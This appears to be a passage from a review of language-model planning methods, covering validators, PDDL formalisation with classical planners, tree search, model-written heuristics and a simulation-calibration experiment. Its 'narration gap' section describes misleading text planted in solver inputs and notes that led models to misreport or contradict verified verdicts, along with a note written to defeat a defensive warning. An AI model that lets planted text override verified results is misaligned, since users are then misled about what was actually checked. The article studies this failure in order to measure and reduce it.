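The experiment's rules were stricter than those of most real systems. Any repeated board ended the trial, and the models could not see which boards had occurred before their last move. A program that tracks visited states could have removed the repeating moves from the options without using any tokens. The result is still informative, because GPT-5-Thinking had solved 30% of the same puzzles when it wrote a whole solution after seeing worked examples of a search procedure. Like the ReAct results in Blocksworld, this suggests that asking for one action at a time can interfere with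 a plan the model might otherwise have worked out in full.

Web agents also waste actions. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that 34.2% of the actions in its tests were redundant, and that models often repeated an action after the website had shown that it failed. Even with high-level plans written by people, the agents completed only 36.4% of the tasks.

### A correction afterwards or many in advance

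In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen measured legality and success separately in five domains, testing DeepSeek V3 on 100 problems in each. One baseline was ReAct written out in a single call, with no outside information. Another was the version mentioned earlier, in which the checker reports once on a complete plan and the model has one chance to correct it, although the paper's main text describes a check on every proposed action.

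Their own method puts corrections into the prompt before the model receives the test problem. The model first attempts training problems, writing its reasoning as named steps, such as listing the legal actions in a state. A simulator finds the first illegal action in each attempt. The program then adds a one-line example to the prompt giving the correct answer for that state, for instance that only north and south are possible from cell (3, 4). The prompt stops changing after 60 training problems. The model then attempts each new problem in one call, without a checker.

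In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of plans that contained only legal actions, and the second is the percentage that also reached the goal.

| Domain | Single prompt | ReAct, no checker | ReAct, one checker report | Corrections in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two rooms on an 8×8 grid | 16 / 0 | 48 / 41 | 55 / 45 | 89 / 89 |
| 10×10 maze | 3 / 0 | 6 / 5 | 6 / 5 | 40 / 21 |
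| Sokoban layout without boxes | 15 / 0 | 19 / 12 | 21 / 13 | 63 / 49 |
| Sokoban with one box | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 46 / 20 |
| Blocksworld with five blocks | 10 / 10 | 46 / 45 | 51 / 51 | 68 / 66 |

The checker's report raised success by at most six points, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 problems per domain. A single report can help fix one mistake, but a plan through a maze may contain several. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about step-wise checking, which would have caught each mistake in turn.

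Corrections in the prompt helped much more, but the resulting legal plans did not always reach the goal. Almost all of them did on the 8×8 grid and in Blocksworld, compared with only about half in the maze and 20 of 46 in Sokoban with a box. Kumar and Cohen suggest that avoiding traps requires looking several moves ahead. An example that labels a push as legal does not show that the box will be stuck three moves later.

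Corrections reduced traps somewhat. In the Sokoban layouts without boxes, the share of legal plans that entered a state counted as unsolvable fell from 50% to 10% after 210 training problems. The published figures do not include this measurement for the version with a box, where a push can create a trap. A benchmark's name does not reliably indicate whether it has dead ends. *SokoBench* (2026), for example, tests models on corridors with one box and no deadlocks.

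Several features of the experiment make the method look more general than the evidence supports. In every domain except Blocksworld, when the model chose a legal but inferior action, the corrections also included the best action for that state, so the model was learning about progress as well as legality. All the 10×10 mazes had the same walls and differed only in where the player started and finished, so a correction about one cell could apply directly to a test problem. The Blocksworld prompt described a routine for solving such tasks and gave a 48% success rate even without corrections.

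The corrections also helped in mazes other than the one they came from, however. A prompt built from 120 problems in the small maze raised success in 15×15 mazes from 9% to 49%. On the 8×8 grid, about 2,000 characters of corrections worked better than 20,000 characters of complete solved examples, which gave a success rate of 9%.

Kumar and Cohen then deliberately corrupted the corrections by adding, removing or replacing actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 55% of the mazes with correct examples, 48% when a tenth of the examples were corrupted, 46% with a fifth and 35% with half. It also solved 35% when a stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the answers. With an ordinary prompt and no corrections, it solved roughly 20%. In all these tests, a simulator still located the first illegal action, so only the content of the correction was unreliable.

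Errors in corrections put in the prompt in advance therefore do gradual damage. A few bad examples are tolerable, but the finished plan still needs a sound validator.

### Planning first or acting at once

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared planning in advance with acting step by step on 50 tasks in five domains. Three were Blocksworld, Gripper and Logistics. The other two, written for the study, involved assigning network traffic to servers and patients to hospital beds. The models saw a description in ordinary English, while a hidden PDDL model determined whether each action was legal and whether the goal had been reached.

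In the offline condition, the model had to return a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. In the online condition, it used tools to look up the goal, the rules or the current state, execute an action, or declare that it had finished. An illegal action ended the run. Executing an action returned only an acknowledgement, so the model saw the new state only if it looked it up, whereas PyPDDLEngine returns the state after every action.

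The study covered four models, six prompting strategies and three kinds of agent in 1,800 runs. The table shows success on the 40 solvable tasks.

| Model | Single prompt, offline | Best prompting strategy, offline | ReAct, online |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |

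Every model did worse when acting online, and no other kind of agent beat ReAct. One alternative recorded lessons from malformed requests. Another had the same model criticise each action before execution. Illegal actions ended 66% of runs with the critic, compared with 67% without it, and 15% of the runs with the critic used up their budget of tool calls.

Only 7.3% of the agents' actions followed a fresh query of the state, although the instructions advised them to check when unsure and warned that one illegal action would end the run. In 58% of the runs that included any action, the agent never queried the state.

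Illegal actions accounted for 84% of the failed online runs on solvable tasks in this study and 89% of the failed offline plans. A checker could have blocked these actions, but it is unclear how many of those runs would then have succeeded. Of all online runs on solvable tasks, 33.3% contained only legal actions and 21.0% succeeded, so more than a third of the fully legal runs still failed.

The study also includes a proof that acting online need not be worse than planning offline. Take any offline planner and build an agent that does the following:

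1. Use four tool calls to obtain the task overview, the objects, the action rules and the current state.
2. Reconstruct the offline task description and run the offline planner on it without touching the environment.
3. Execute the resulting plan π one action at a time.
4. Announce that the goal has been reached.

This agent uses 4 + |π| + 1 tool calls, where |π| is the number of actions in the plan. If that fits within the budget, the agent succeeds whenever the offline planner does. The online environment starts in the same state as the offline check and responds to actions in the same way, so an action is legal online exactly when it is legal offline. If the planner reports that the task is unsolvable, the agent passes on that answer.

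Every successful offline plan in the experiment would have fitted within the call budget, which was 20 calls or three times the length of the shortest plan, whichever was larger. For example, a task whose shortest plan had ten actions allowed 30 calls, enough to execute a 25-action plan.

Other conditions matter more outside the experiment. The proof assumes that actions have predictable results, so a robot whose gripper sometimes slips could fail partway through a valid plan. It also requires the tools to describe the same task as the offline text. In one published example, the offline text gives the goal as running all three batches of traffic on a named server, while the online text gives it as consolidating them onto one server "if possible". A careful reader can work out that the goals are the same, but the vaguer online wording may account for part of the gap.

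The proof shows only that a suitable agent exists. ReAct agents usually behaved differently from the agent in the proof because they began acting before they had a complete plan. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues consider this the most likely cause of the gap. A builder can prevent it by having the model write a whole plan first, then checking each action just before execution and replanning if the world has changed.

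These were older models without built-in reasoning, and each configuration ran only once. No difference between prompting strategies or kinds of agent remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Newer reasoning models might narrow the gap between online and offline results, but no one seems to have repeated the study with them.

### Recognising an impossible task

A task is unsolvable if its starting state is already a dead end. Ten of the 50 tasks in the same study were unsolvable. In one, a package had to reach a city that had no truck, and in another the goal was a circular tower of blocks. The models identified the task as unsolvable in only 32 of 360 runs, or 8.9%. Of the 22 correct answers offline, 13 were for a single task in which a robot had no usable gripper. The models did not identify any of the impossible Blocksworld tasks offline. Online, about nine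 in ten of the missed cases ended when the agent attempted an illegal action.

In 1,440 runs on solvable tasks, these models wrongly called a task impossible only once, so their "unsolvable" answers were nearly always right. The false alarms from o1-preview and Claude Haiku 4.5 show that this is not true of every model. An "unsolvable" answer needs checking just as a plan does, but a plan validator cannot check it.

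A planner can sometimes show quickly that a goal is unreachable. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) compared programs on impossible tasks whose actions take time. The planner OPTIC identified 101 tasks in one domain as unsolvable before starting its search, because no robot had enough battery charge to move. In another domain, every program struggled because the proof required either recognizing that certain repair actions were interchangeable or using special knowledge of the domain, and none of the programs did either.

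A sensible procedure is to run a quick test such as the delete relaxation first, then a complete planner with a time limit. If the planner runs out of time, a plan may still exist, so the system should report to the user that the search was inconclusive instead of reporting that no plan exists.

### Estimating the distance to the goal

A progress signal could help a model choose among legal actions without giving it the answer. *ProLoop* (2026) observes that robot planning systems usually infer progress indirectly or check it only at certain points, and that continuous signals have received little study. The simplest estimate of progress is the number of unmet goal conditions, but the three-block task showed that this count can reward a model for burying A.

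Schepanowski and Ling tested a more accurate signal. When a model failed an 8-puzzle, they let it continue from the last good position for up to three more attempts. In one condition, they also told it the exact length of the shortest remaining solution. With a prompt that demonstrated a search procedure, GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose from 30% to 68%. This gain reflects the combined effect of the hint, error messages, extra attempts and saved progress. When the prompt instead gave worked examples of ordinary step-by-step reasoning, more detailed feedback lowered the same model's success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini both reached at most 18%, and they could do so by continuing from the saved position without any feedback.

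Even in the best result, GPT-5-Thinking took an average of 24 minutes and about 75,000 tokens for each puzzle it solved, and its solutions averaged 49 moves when 21 would have been enough. The hint also came from a program that had already found a shortest solution. Such a program could return the solution itself, so exact distances are more useful for research than for a working system.

Rough estimates take less computation, and a search program can use them even when they are sometimes wrong. Language models can write the code that computes them. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026), a planner broke large tasks into smaller ones and chose which option to explore next using model-written code. With a limit of 10,000 search steps, the planner solved 116 and 91 problems using two versions of this code, compared with 83 and 86 using two standard estimates.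 An error in such code usually makes the search slower, whereas a model that follows a misleading estimate directly may never recover.

### Tree search with the model as a guide

Another remedy is to let the system backtrack, as in Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method that keeps several partial solutions and can return to one it set aside. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) divides the method into four jobs: proposing next steps, estimating how promising each partial solution is, testing for the goal, and deciding which partial solution to extend. In the three-block task, the model might propose both "pick up B" and "unstack C from A". If the branch that starts with "pick up B" goes badly, the search program can return to the other one.

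This differs from classical search in two ways. The model proposes only some of the possible actions, so the search is incomplete and can miss the only route to the goal. The search also stores partial solutions as text, and different texts can describe the same arrangement of blocks. Unless the program can work out the underlying state, it may explore the same position many times. Sharon notes that an outside validator can discard illegal steps before they enter the tree. A PDDL simulator would also supply the exact state, making repetitions easy to detect.

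Later methods often leave more of these jobs to the model. In Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), a separate model call estimates the chance of success from each state, from 0 to 1. After a failure, the model writes down what went wrong, and the program drops similar branches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that LATS takes 10 to 50 times the usual computation per task. *SPIRAL* (2025) has language models propose each action, predict its result and judge its value. The program then uses these judgements to decide where to search next. Because a model can wrongly predict that an illegal action will work, this sort of search does not guarantee that actions are legal.

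The evidence for these methods is mixed. *PlanU* (2025) tested three small models on Blocksworld tasks that needed two to eight actions, with a 20% chance that any action would fail and leave the blocks where they were. Tree of Thoughts did better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. RAP, which uses a language model to predict the results of actions during a search, did better still, and the PlanU method, which was designed for uncertain results, did best.

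In the tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, Tree of Thoughts lowered success for three of the four models and used about 22 times as many tokens as a single prompt. Self-Refine, in which the model corrects its own draft, used about five times as many tokens as a single prompt and never raised success by more than five points. Tree of Thoughts used so many tokens because it made 23 calls, each of which repeated the task description. At each of six levels, the program made two calls for each partial plan, one to propose three continuations and one to score them, and then kept the two best plans. A final call completed the plan.

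This search had no checker, so an illegal action could survive in both of the plans that the program kept. The search also covered at most 18 actions before the model had to generate the rest of the plan at once, although the longest task needed 63. Kumar and Cohen's similar search, also without a checker, solved 12% of the problems on the 8×8 grid and none in the maze. Both results are evidence against branching guided only by the model's own scores, but they do not show how well a model would guide a search in which a simulator removed illegal actions and dead ends.

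*TESS* (2026) gives more of the work to the program, which simulates the effect of each action, skips states it has already visited and uses A* search. A* ranks each state by the number of actions taken so far plus an estimate of the number remaining, which here is the number of unmet goal conditions. In the three-block task, A* might well stack B on C first, because that reduces the number of unmet conditions. But the only legal action from there leads back to a state already visited, so the search drops that branch and tries unstacking C instead.

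TESS uses the language model only to remove legal actions that make no sense in the current situation. This keeps the search manageable when a room contains many objects, but the model might also remove an action the plan needs. In the three-block task, it might discard unstacking C as irrelevant because that action achieves neither of the two goal conditions. Every valid plan includes unstacking C, so the search would then fail on a solvable task.

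## Letting a solver find the plan

A language model can also leave the search for a plan to a classical planner. The model then only translates the user's request into a formal task description and the finished plan into ordinary words. In a 2026 test on 106 tasks, this approach solved 89.6%, compared with 74.5% when the same model wrote the plans itself, but it used about twenty times as many tokens. The planner never includes an illegal action in a plan, so the remaining errors are mostly in the task description, and the planner cannot detect all of them.

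### From a request to a plan

A complete system works in six steps:

1. The model writes the task file in PDDL, and also the domain file if nobody has supplied one.
2. A parser checks that the files follow the notation and agree with each other.
3. If the parser reports an error, the model repairs the file.
4. The planner searches for a plan. If it finds that none exists, the model may revise the files.
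5. A validator checks the plan.
6. The model, or a fixed template, turns the plan into ordinary language or robot commands.

In the three-block task, suppose the user says where the blocks are and asks for a stack "in the order A, B, C", meaning from top to bottom. The model's first draft might be:

```
(:init (on C A) (on-table A) (on-table B)
       (clear C) (clear B) (empty))
(:goal (and (on C B) (on B A)))
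```

The draft uses the predicate `empty`, but the domain file calls it `arm-empty`, so the parser rejects the draft. If the model only deletes the unknown fact, the file parses, but PDDL treats missing facts as false, so the arm is neither empty nor holding anything. No action is then legal, and the planner reports that the task has no solution. Once the model adds `(arm-empty)`, the planner finds a six-action plan that puts C on the table, B on A and C on B.

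The validator accepts the plan, but the plan puts A at the bottom and the user wanted it on top. The model read the order from bottom to top. The resulting goal is consistent with everything in the two files, so the parser, the planner and the validator cannot detect the mistake. They guarantee only that the plan is valid for the task in the files, which may not be the task the user meant. A simple precaution is to show the user the goal in plain words, such as "A at the bottom, C on top", before anyone carries out the plan.

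### LLM+P

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this division of labour for language models. A human expert writes the domain file once. For each new request, GPT-4 writes a task file, using one worked example of a description and its task file. Fast Downward then spends up to 200 seconds searching for a plan, which GPT-4 translates back into English.

The table compares this with asking GPT-4 for the plan directly, also with a worked example. It counts any correct plan, even if it is longer than necessary.

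| Domain (20 tasks each) | GPT-4 writes the plan | GPT-4 writes the task file, planner solves it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Barman (mixing drinks) | 0% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 30% | 90% |
| Floortile (painting a floor) | 0% | 0% |
| Grippers (carrying objects) | 50% | 100% |
| Storage (moving crates) | 25% | 85% |
| Termes (building structures) | 0% | 20% |
| Tyreworld (changing tyres) | 15% | 90% |

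The planner route solved 97 of the 140 tasks and direct planning solved 24. Without the worked example, the planner route solved none, because GPT-4 lacked information about which predicates to use. In one such attempt, it invented the predicate `empty` and left out the fact that the bottom block was on the table.

The planner's settings also mattered. In Barman, the planner solved only 20% of the tasks in time when set to guarantee a shortest plan, but all of them when set to accept any valid plan.

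Some of the failures probably came from writing PDDL directly. Saraiva and Kirste, in *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, cite a later method in which GPT-4 wrote a simpler intermediate description and a program compiled it into PDDL. With worked examples, this method correctly formalised all 140 tasks in the same seven domains.

### Building the task file in steps

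In Saraiva and Kirste's own method, the model builds the problem description through tool calls, with separate operations for declaring objects, initial facts and goals and for undoing a declaration. A planning library stores the current description and rejects any change that doesn't fit the domain, such as a fact about an undeclared object. The domain file is fixed and correct.

One study tested two open models with about 120 billion parameters on 2,550 tasks in Blocksworld, Logistics and Rovers. A description counted as accurate only if it matched the reference exactly, apart from object names.

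| | Qwen 3.5 | GPT-OSS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inaccurate descriptions, whole file written as text | 7.06% | 5.53% |
| Inaccurate descriptions, tool calls | 0.24% | 0.59% |
| Invalid plans, tool calls | 0.08% | 0.47% |

Every invalid plan came from an inaccurate description. Of the 21 inaccurate descriptions that the tool-call method produced, seven still led to valid plans because the mistakes did not matter. One mistake that did matter put a package in the wrong place, but every name and type was correct, so the library could not detect it.

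Building the description piece by piece may not be the main reason for the improvement. GPT-OSS often declared a whole task in one call, and runs with such a call were 99.5% accurate. Saraiva and Kirste credit the library's checks, but the model's own review also helped. Before the planner ran, the system asked the model to compare its description with the user's words. Across both models, 176 of 5,100 descriptions were inaccurate before this review, and the first review corrected 141. The method that wrote whole files included the same review, so the review alone cannot explain the gap between the two methods.

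Error rates would probably be higher in ordinary use, because the test requests came from templates that stated nearly every fact explicitly. A real user may leave out something obvious or use one word for two things.

### What planner feedback can repair

A planner's report that a task is unsolvable can help a model find a missing fact. In a Logistics task, for example, the model may list a truck, a package and a destination but forget the road between two places. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fed parser and planner errors back to the model for up to five rounds. They supplied the domain file and tested the method on 1,000 solvable tasks in 13 domains.

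They also fine-tuned the models on pairs of descriptions and task files. The table gives the share of parseable files that have a solution.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with planner feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.7% | 80.1% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.8% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 32.4% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 29.7% | 37.6% |

For three of the four models, fine-tuning produced nearly all of the gain and feedback added less than four points. Fine-tuning made the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, worse, and feedback only brought it back to its original level. The experiment did not test feedback on the original models, which had far more errors to repair, so it provides little evidence of how much feedback would help a system without fine-tuning.

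A solvable file may also describe the wrong task. If the user's map has no road between two places, a model revising the file to make the task solvable may add one. A repair loop should therefore accept "no plan exists" as an answer and check each change against the original request.

Jiang and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned Llama model, paired with a planner, against larger models that wrote plans directly. On 600 Blocksworld tasks with misleading names, Llama with the planner scored 87.3%, GLM-5 scored 82.0%, Claude 4.6 scored 60.5% and GPT-5.2 scored 6.2%. Names make no difference to a planner, so a large advantage is plausible. But the Llama score appears to count files that the planner could solve, without checking each plan against the original task, so the comparison overstates its advantage.

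### Writing the domain file as well

Writing the domain file is harder because its errors affect every task that uses it. In *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu had nine models write roughly 100 domain files from descriptions of the predicates and actions. They compared three ways of dividing the work and allowed up to three rounds of correction using a parser's error messages.

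| What the model writes in each step | Files that parse at first | After corrections | Match with reference preconditions, after corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole file | 32.4% | 87.0% | 57.1 |
| One action | 64.9% | 93.3% | 64.1 |
| One part of an action | 61.1% | 92.7% | 63.6 |

The last column is an F1 score out of 100, which falls when the model omits a precondition or adds a wrong one. By this measure, many files that parsed were still not faithful after correction. Tantakoun and colleagues suggest that preconditions are difficult because descriptions often say what an action does without saying what it requires. For example, someone explaining Blocksworld would probably not mention that the arm can't pull a block out from under another one.

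Writing one action at a time looks like the best compromise. With Claude Sonnet 4, the whole set of domains cost $8.12 when the model wrote entire files, $22.48 when it wrote one action at a time, and $39.78 when it wrote smaller parts, which brought no further improvement.

Asking another model to review each action did not solve the problem. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed the work of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of files that parsed rose from 95% to 97%, but the precondition score fell from 65.9 to 55.2. The reviewers often recommended deleting conditions that the action needed.

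### PDDLCoder

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) has a model write both files much as a coding agent writes software. The model starts from an ordinary description that names the actions but doesn't give their preconditions or effects. It can create and edit files, run a parser, call Fast Downward and ask for a review of the resulting plan, in any order, for up to 50 rounds.

The reviewer is another call to a language model. It is given the original description and the plan but not the PDDL, so it has to judge whether the actions make sense in the situation described. In one domain, a robot arm sorts rings on pegs, and models often wrote PDDL that let the arm take a ring from underneath another. The planner used this impossible move, and the reviewer could flag it.

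The August 2026 test had 106 tasks in four domains that were not in the training or development sets. A separate simulator checked whether each final plan worked. All the methods in the table used DeepSeek v4 Flash.

| Method | Solved | Mean input tokens | Mean output tokens | Tokens per solved task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDDLCoder | 95 (89.6%) | 172,979 | 32,809 | 229,600 |
| Chain-of-thought planning | 79 (74.5%) | 2,474 | 7,410 | 13,300 |
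| ISR-LLM | 74 (69.8%) | 13,467 | 22,759 | 51,900 |
| NL2Plan | 48 (45.3%) | 149,728 | 44,023 | 427,900 |

In chain-of-thought planning, the model reasons in text and then writes the plan itself. ISR-LLM also has the model check its own plan. NL2Plan writes both PDDL files in a fixed sequence of steps and leaves the search to a planner, but its result shows that this does not help if the files are poor. NL2Plan failed to produce valid PDDL for 34 tasks, sometimes because it could not change a faulty action name after writing it.

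PDDLCoder solved 16 more tasks than chain-of-thought planning, using about 1.3 million extra tokens for each additional task solved. Fourteen of the 16 came from Satellite, where PDDLCoder solved 34 of 36 tasks and chain-of-thought planning solved 20. The two tied in the elevator domain, and chain-of-thought planning did slightly better on the ring tasks. However, chain-of-thought planning failed on every task with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved the largest task in the set. Each method ran only once, so small differences mean little.

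In nine of PDDLCoder's 11 failures, the planner found a plan that did not work in the simulator. Without the reviewer, there were 28 such plans, and the number of solved tasks fell from 95 to 73. The reviewer's success and the poor results in the domain-file benchmark suggest that a language model may be better at spotting an absurd action in a plan than a missing condition in PDDL. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so this needs a direct test.

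The method's success also depends heavily on the model. Gemma 4 31B solved 65 tasks and gpt-oss-120b solved 56, but Llama 4 Scout solved none because it rarely wrote valid PDDL. Laule and colleagues found that the weakest models often repeated the same invalid edit until they ran out of rounds.

### When a formal model already exists

If someone has already written a correct formal model, a language model may add nothing useful to the search for a plan. *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (Mendez-Mendez, 2025) tested this on simulated robots. The tasks used PDDLStream, an extension of PDDL for problems that also involve geometry. The planner chooses actions and also calls small programs that propose positions, grasps and collision-free paths.

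Mendez-Mendez built 16 variants of two existing planning systems in which a language model chose the actions, the positions or both. The existing system still checked the results and prompted the model again after a failure. The study comprised 13,750 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and each run had a 300-second time limit.

The systems without a language model had the best overall success rates and were much faster. Some language-model variants matched them on box-packing tasks, but all did poorly on a longer task with two exploration robots. Faster models that answered without lengthy reasoning generally did better than those that reasoned first, because the planner could correct many quick mistakes within the time limit. A longer limit might change this, but robots have to act within a reasonable time.

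Mendez-Mendez also had the models write the PDDLStream description themselves, and this worked badly. Some descriptions ignored collisions. In others, the goal was already true at the start, so an empty plan would have been valid. A program can easily flag an empty plan, but a partly wrong goal is much harder to notice.

### The narration gap

A language model can still misreport a correct plan to the user. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, studied this reporting step with logic problems. A solver determined whether a formula could be true, a checker confirmed the verdict, and a language model reported the answer.

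Under neutral conditions, four of the five open models always reported the solver's verdict correctly, and the fifth reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. When the researchers added misleading text to the formula or to an accompanying note, such as a claim that the solver's result was out of date, the models gave the wrong conclusion 61% of the time. In more than half of these cases, they stated the verdict correctly and then contradicted it, so a program that checked only the stated verdict would have missed the error.

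A prompt warning the models not to trust such text reduced the rate to 14%, but a note written to counter the warning raised it to 43%. Huang and Deng recommend printing the solver's result directly instead of having the model report it.

The experiment used yes-or-no answers. Plans can go wrong in more ways, because a model can drop, reorder or rename an action. In the PDDLCoder study, a model converted correct plans into the simulator's format, and 98.1% of the converted plans worked. Where the format is fixed, a template avoids this loss by turning `(stack A B)` into "Stack A on B", for example, and the model can add an explanation underneath.

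### Programs that the model writes once

A planner needs PDDL, but a simpler search program needs only two functions. The successor function returns every state that a legal action can lead to, and the goal test checks whether a state satisfies the goal. In the Thought of Search method, a language model writes both functions once, and an ordinary search program then calls them as often as necessary.

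For Blocksworld, the successor function would return two states from the three-block starting position, one with the arm holding C and one with the arm holding B. Breadth-first search would then continue without calling the model again, whereas Tree of Thoughts calls the model throughout its search. The generated code can still contain errors. If the successor function allows an illegal move, the search can produce invalid plans, and if it omits a legal move, a solvable task can look impossible. Testing the function on a few hand-checked states can help catch both errors.

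A model can also write the heuristic for a search, which is safer because the search program still applies the correct action rules. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, the planner runs the model's setup code once and then calls its heuristic function for every position it examines. On tasks where this code did better than a standard heuristic, the planner typically examined 2% as many positions in Rover as it did with the standard heuristic, and 92% as many in Towers.

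*Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) compared model-written heuristics, which guide a search, with model-written policies, which choose the next action directly. Each model wrote ten candidates of each kind per domain, and a test on training problems selected the best. Policies were faster on simple problems, while search with a heuristic solved more of the complex ones. These programs were competitive with ordinary planners only in easy domains.

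If the user needs the shortest plan, the heuristic must also be admissible, meaning it never overestimates the number of steps left. A* search can then guarantee an optimal plan. *LeanPlan* (2026) pairs model-written heuristics with proofs that they are admissible.

### Spreading the cost over many tasks

PDDLCoder wrote both files again for every task, although all the tasks in a domain could share one domain file. Suppose that a reusable domain file costs F tokens to write, each later request costs g tokens to translate, and direct planning costs c tokens per task. Over N tasks,

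average cost with a reusable file = F/N + g

and the file pays for itself once N exceeds F/(c − g). PDDLCoder's average of about 206,000 tokens per task is a reasonable guess for F, and chain-of-thought planning used about 9,900, which gives c. If translating a request takes 3,000 tokens, the break-even point is 206,000/6,900, or about 30 tasks.

| Number of tasks | Reusable file, tokens per task | Direct planning, tokens per task |
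| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 209,000 | 9,900 |
| 10 | 23,600 | 9,900 |
| 30 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| 100 | 5,100 | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 3,200 | 9,900 |

The same calculation applies to a heuristic or a successor function. If requests come from a form or a database, a program can write the task file and g falls to zero. Reuse also justifies a careful human review that nobody would do for every request. The review is essential because an error in a shared file can affect all 1,000 tasks.

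### When a solver is not an option

Using a solver requires a person or model to specify what each action needs and what it changes, which often isn't possible. The effect of an apology on an angry customer has no reliable formal description, and a robot in an unfamiliar building has no information yet about which doors open. Classical PDDL also assumes that actions have predictable results. Extensions can handle probabilities and durations, but the formalisation studies described here cover few such tasks.

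A formal model may also be too hard to search in the time available, as Fast Downward's failures in the PyPDDLEngine comparison illustrate. For a small, one-off task, writing and checking a domain file may take longer than checking a plan by hand.

Many practical tasks can only be partly formalized. A travel planner, for example, can give a solver the prices, opening hours and connections, and leave the traveller's tastes to the language model. The solver can then guarantee that the plan fits the budget and the timetable, but not that the traveller will like it.

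## Checks that return a measured error or a confidence level

Some tasks have no illegal actions. A researcher can run a disease simulation with almost any inputs, but the output should match recorded cases, and a program can measure the error. Other tasks have right and wrong actions but no written rules to distinguish them. If a user says "the bowl" and there are two bowls, no precondition determines which one the user meant, but a program can estimate when to trust the model's choice.

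"Calibration" can mean adjusting a simulation's inputs until its output fits the data, or making stated confidence match accuracy, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

### Fitting a cancer simulation

In a 2026 experiment, a language model calibrated a simulation of anal cancer in HIV-positive men who have sex with men. The simulation supports decisions about screening. Its ten unknown inputs are the yearly probabilities that a precancerous lesion will clear up, one for each five-year age group from 30 to 79. A lower probability leaves more men with lesions, so the simulated cancer rate rises. The target was the observed cancer rate in each of the eight age groups from 40 to 79.

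The procedure had five steps:

1. The language model reads the simulation's source code and summarises how the inputs affect the output.
2. A control program runs the simulation with a starting guess.
3. The program sends the model the total error, along with the size and direction of the error in each age group.
4. The model explains what it wants to change and proposes ten new values.
5. The program checks that the values are allowed, runs the simulation and returns to step 3, for 15 proposals in all.

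The model, Qwen3.6 27B, could not run or change the simulation itself, so a bad proposal could do no more than waste a run.

The researchers compared this loop with two conventional methods. Nelder-Mead keeps a small set of trial points and repeatedly tries to replace the worst one. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses it to predict the error at untried settings, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. The method then tries a setting where the predicted error is low or the uncertainty is high. The experiment used BAxUS, a version that can handle many inputs.

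Each method ran ten times without constraints and ten times under a rule that lesions must not become more likely to clear up with age. The errors below are means for the unconstrained runs and medians for the constrained runs. The last column converts each error into a typical miss, as a percentage of the average observed cancer rate.

| Method | Age rule | Simulation runs | Error | Typical miss |
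| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nelder-Mead | No | 486 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 6% |
| BAxUS | No | 110 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1% |
| Language model | No | 16 | 8.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.3% |
| Nelder-Mead | Yes | 21,917 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 20% |
| BAxUS | Yes | 110 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1% |
| Language model | Yes | 16 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1% |

Without the rule, the language model's median error was 27 times lower than BAxUS's, and its mean error was about 16 times lower. With the rule, BAxUS was slightly more accurate. The error is a sum of squares, which exaggerates these differences. Observed rates of a rare cancer are unlikely to be accurate to within 1%, so the smaller number of runs is probably more useful than the lower error.

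A close fit also doesn't prove that the inputs are right, because with ten inputs and only eight targets, many combinations can fit equally well. Without the age rule, the fitted probabilities jumped up and down between neighbouring age groups even though the simulated cancer rates matched the data.

The researchers added the rule to the language model's prompt in one sentence, while BAxUS needed nine numerical functions and a statistical model for each. This comparison slightly overstates the work saved, because the control program still had to test the same nine inequalities before each run.

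### The first guess and the last

The experiment included no separate single-guess test, but the log of one run without the age rule shows how much the later proposals contributed.

| Proposal | Input values | Error | Simulated rates compared with observed rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting guess | All 0.40 | – | About 23–24% too low |
| First | All 0.25 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 10–20% too high |
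| Second | 0.28 to 0.33 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | From 7.5% too low to 3.7% too high |
| Last | 0.28 to 0.32 | 4.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | Within 0.5% |

The first proposal's error was about 5,700 times the last one's, even though the model had already seen the result of the starting guess, which a one-shot prompt would not include. In the published log of a run with the age rule, the second proposal achieved 99% of the total improvement, so a user with a slow simulation might reasonably stop after a few trials.

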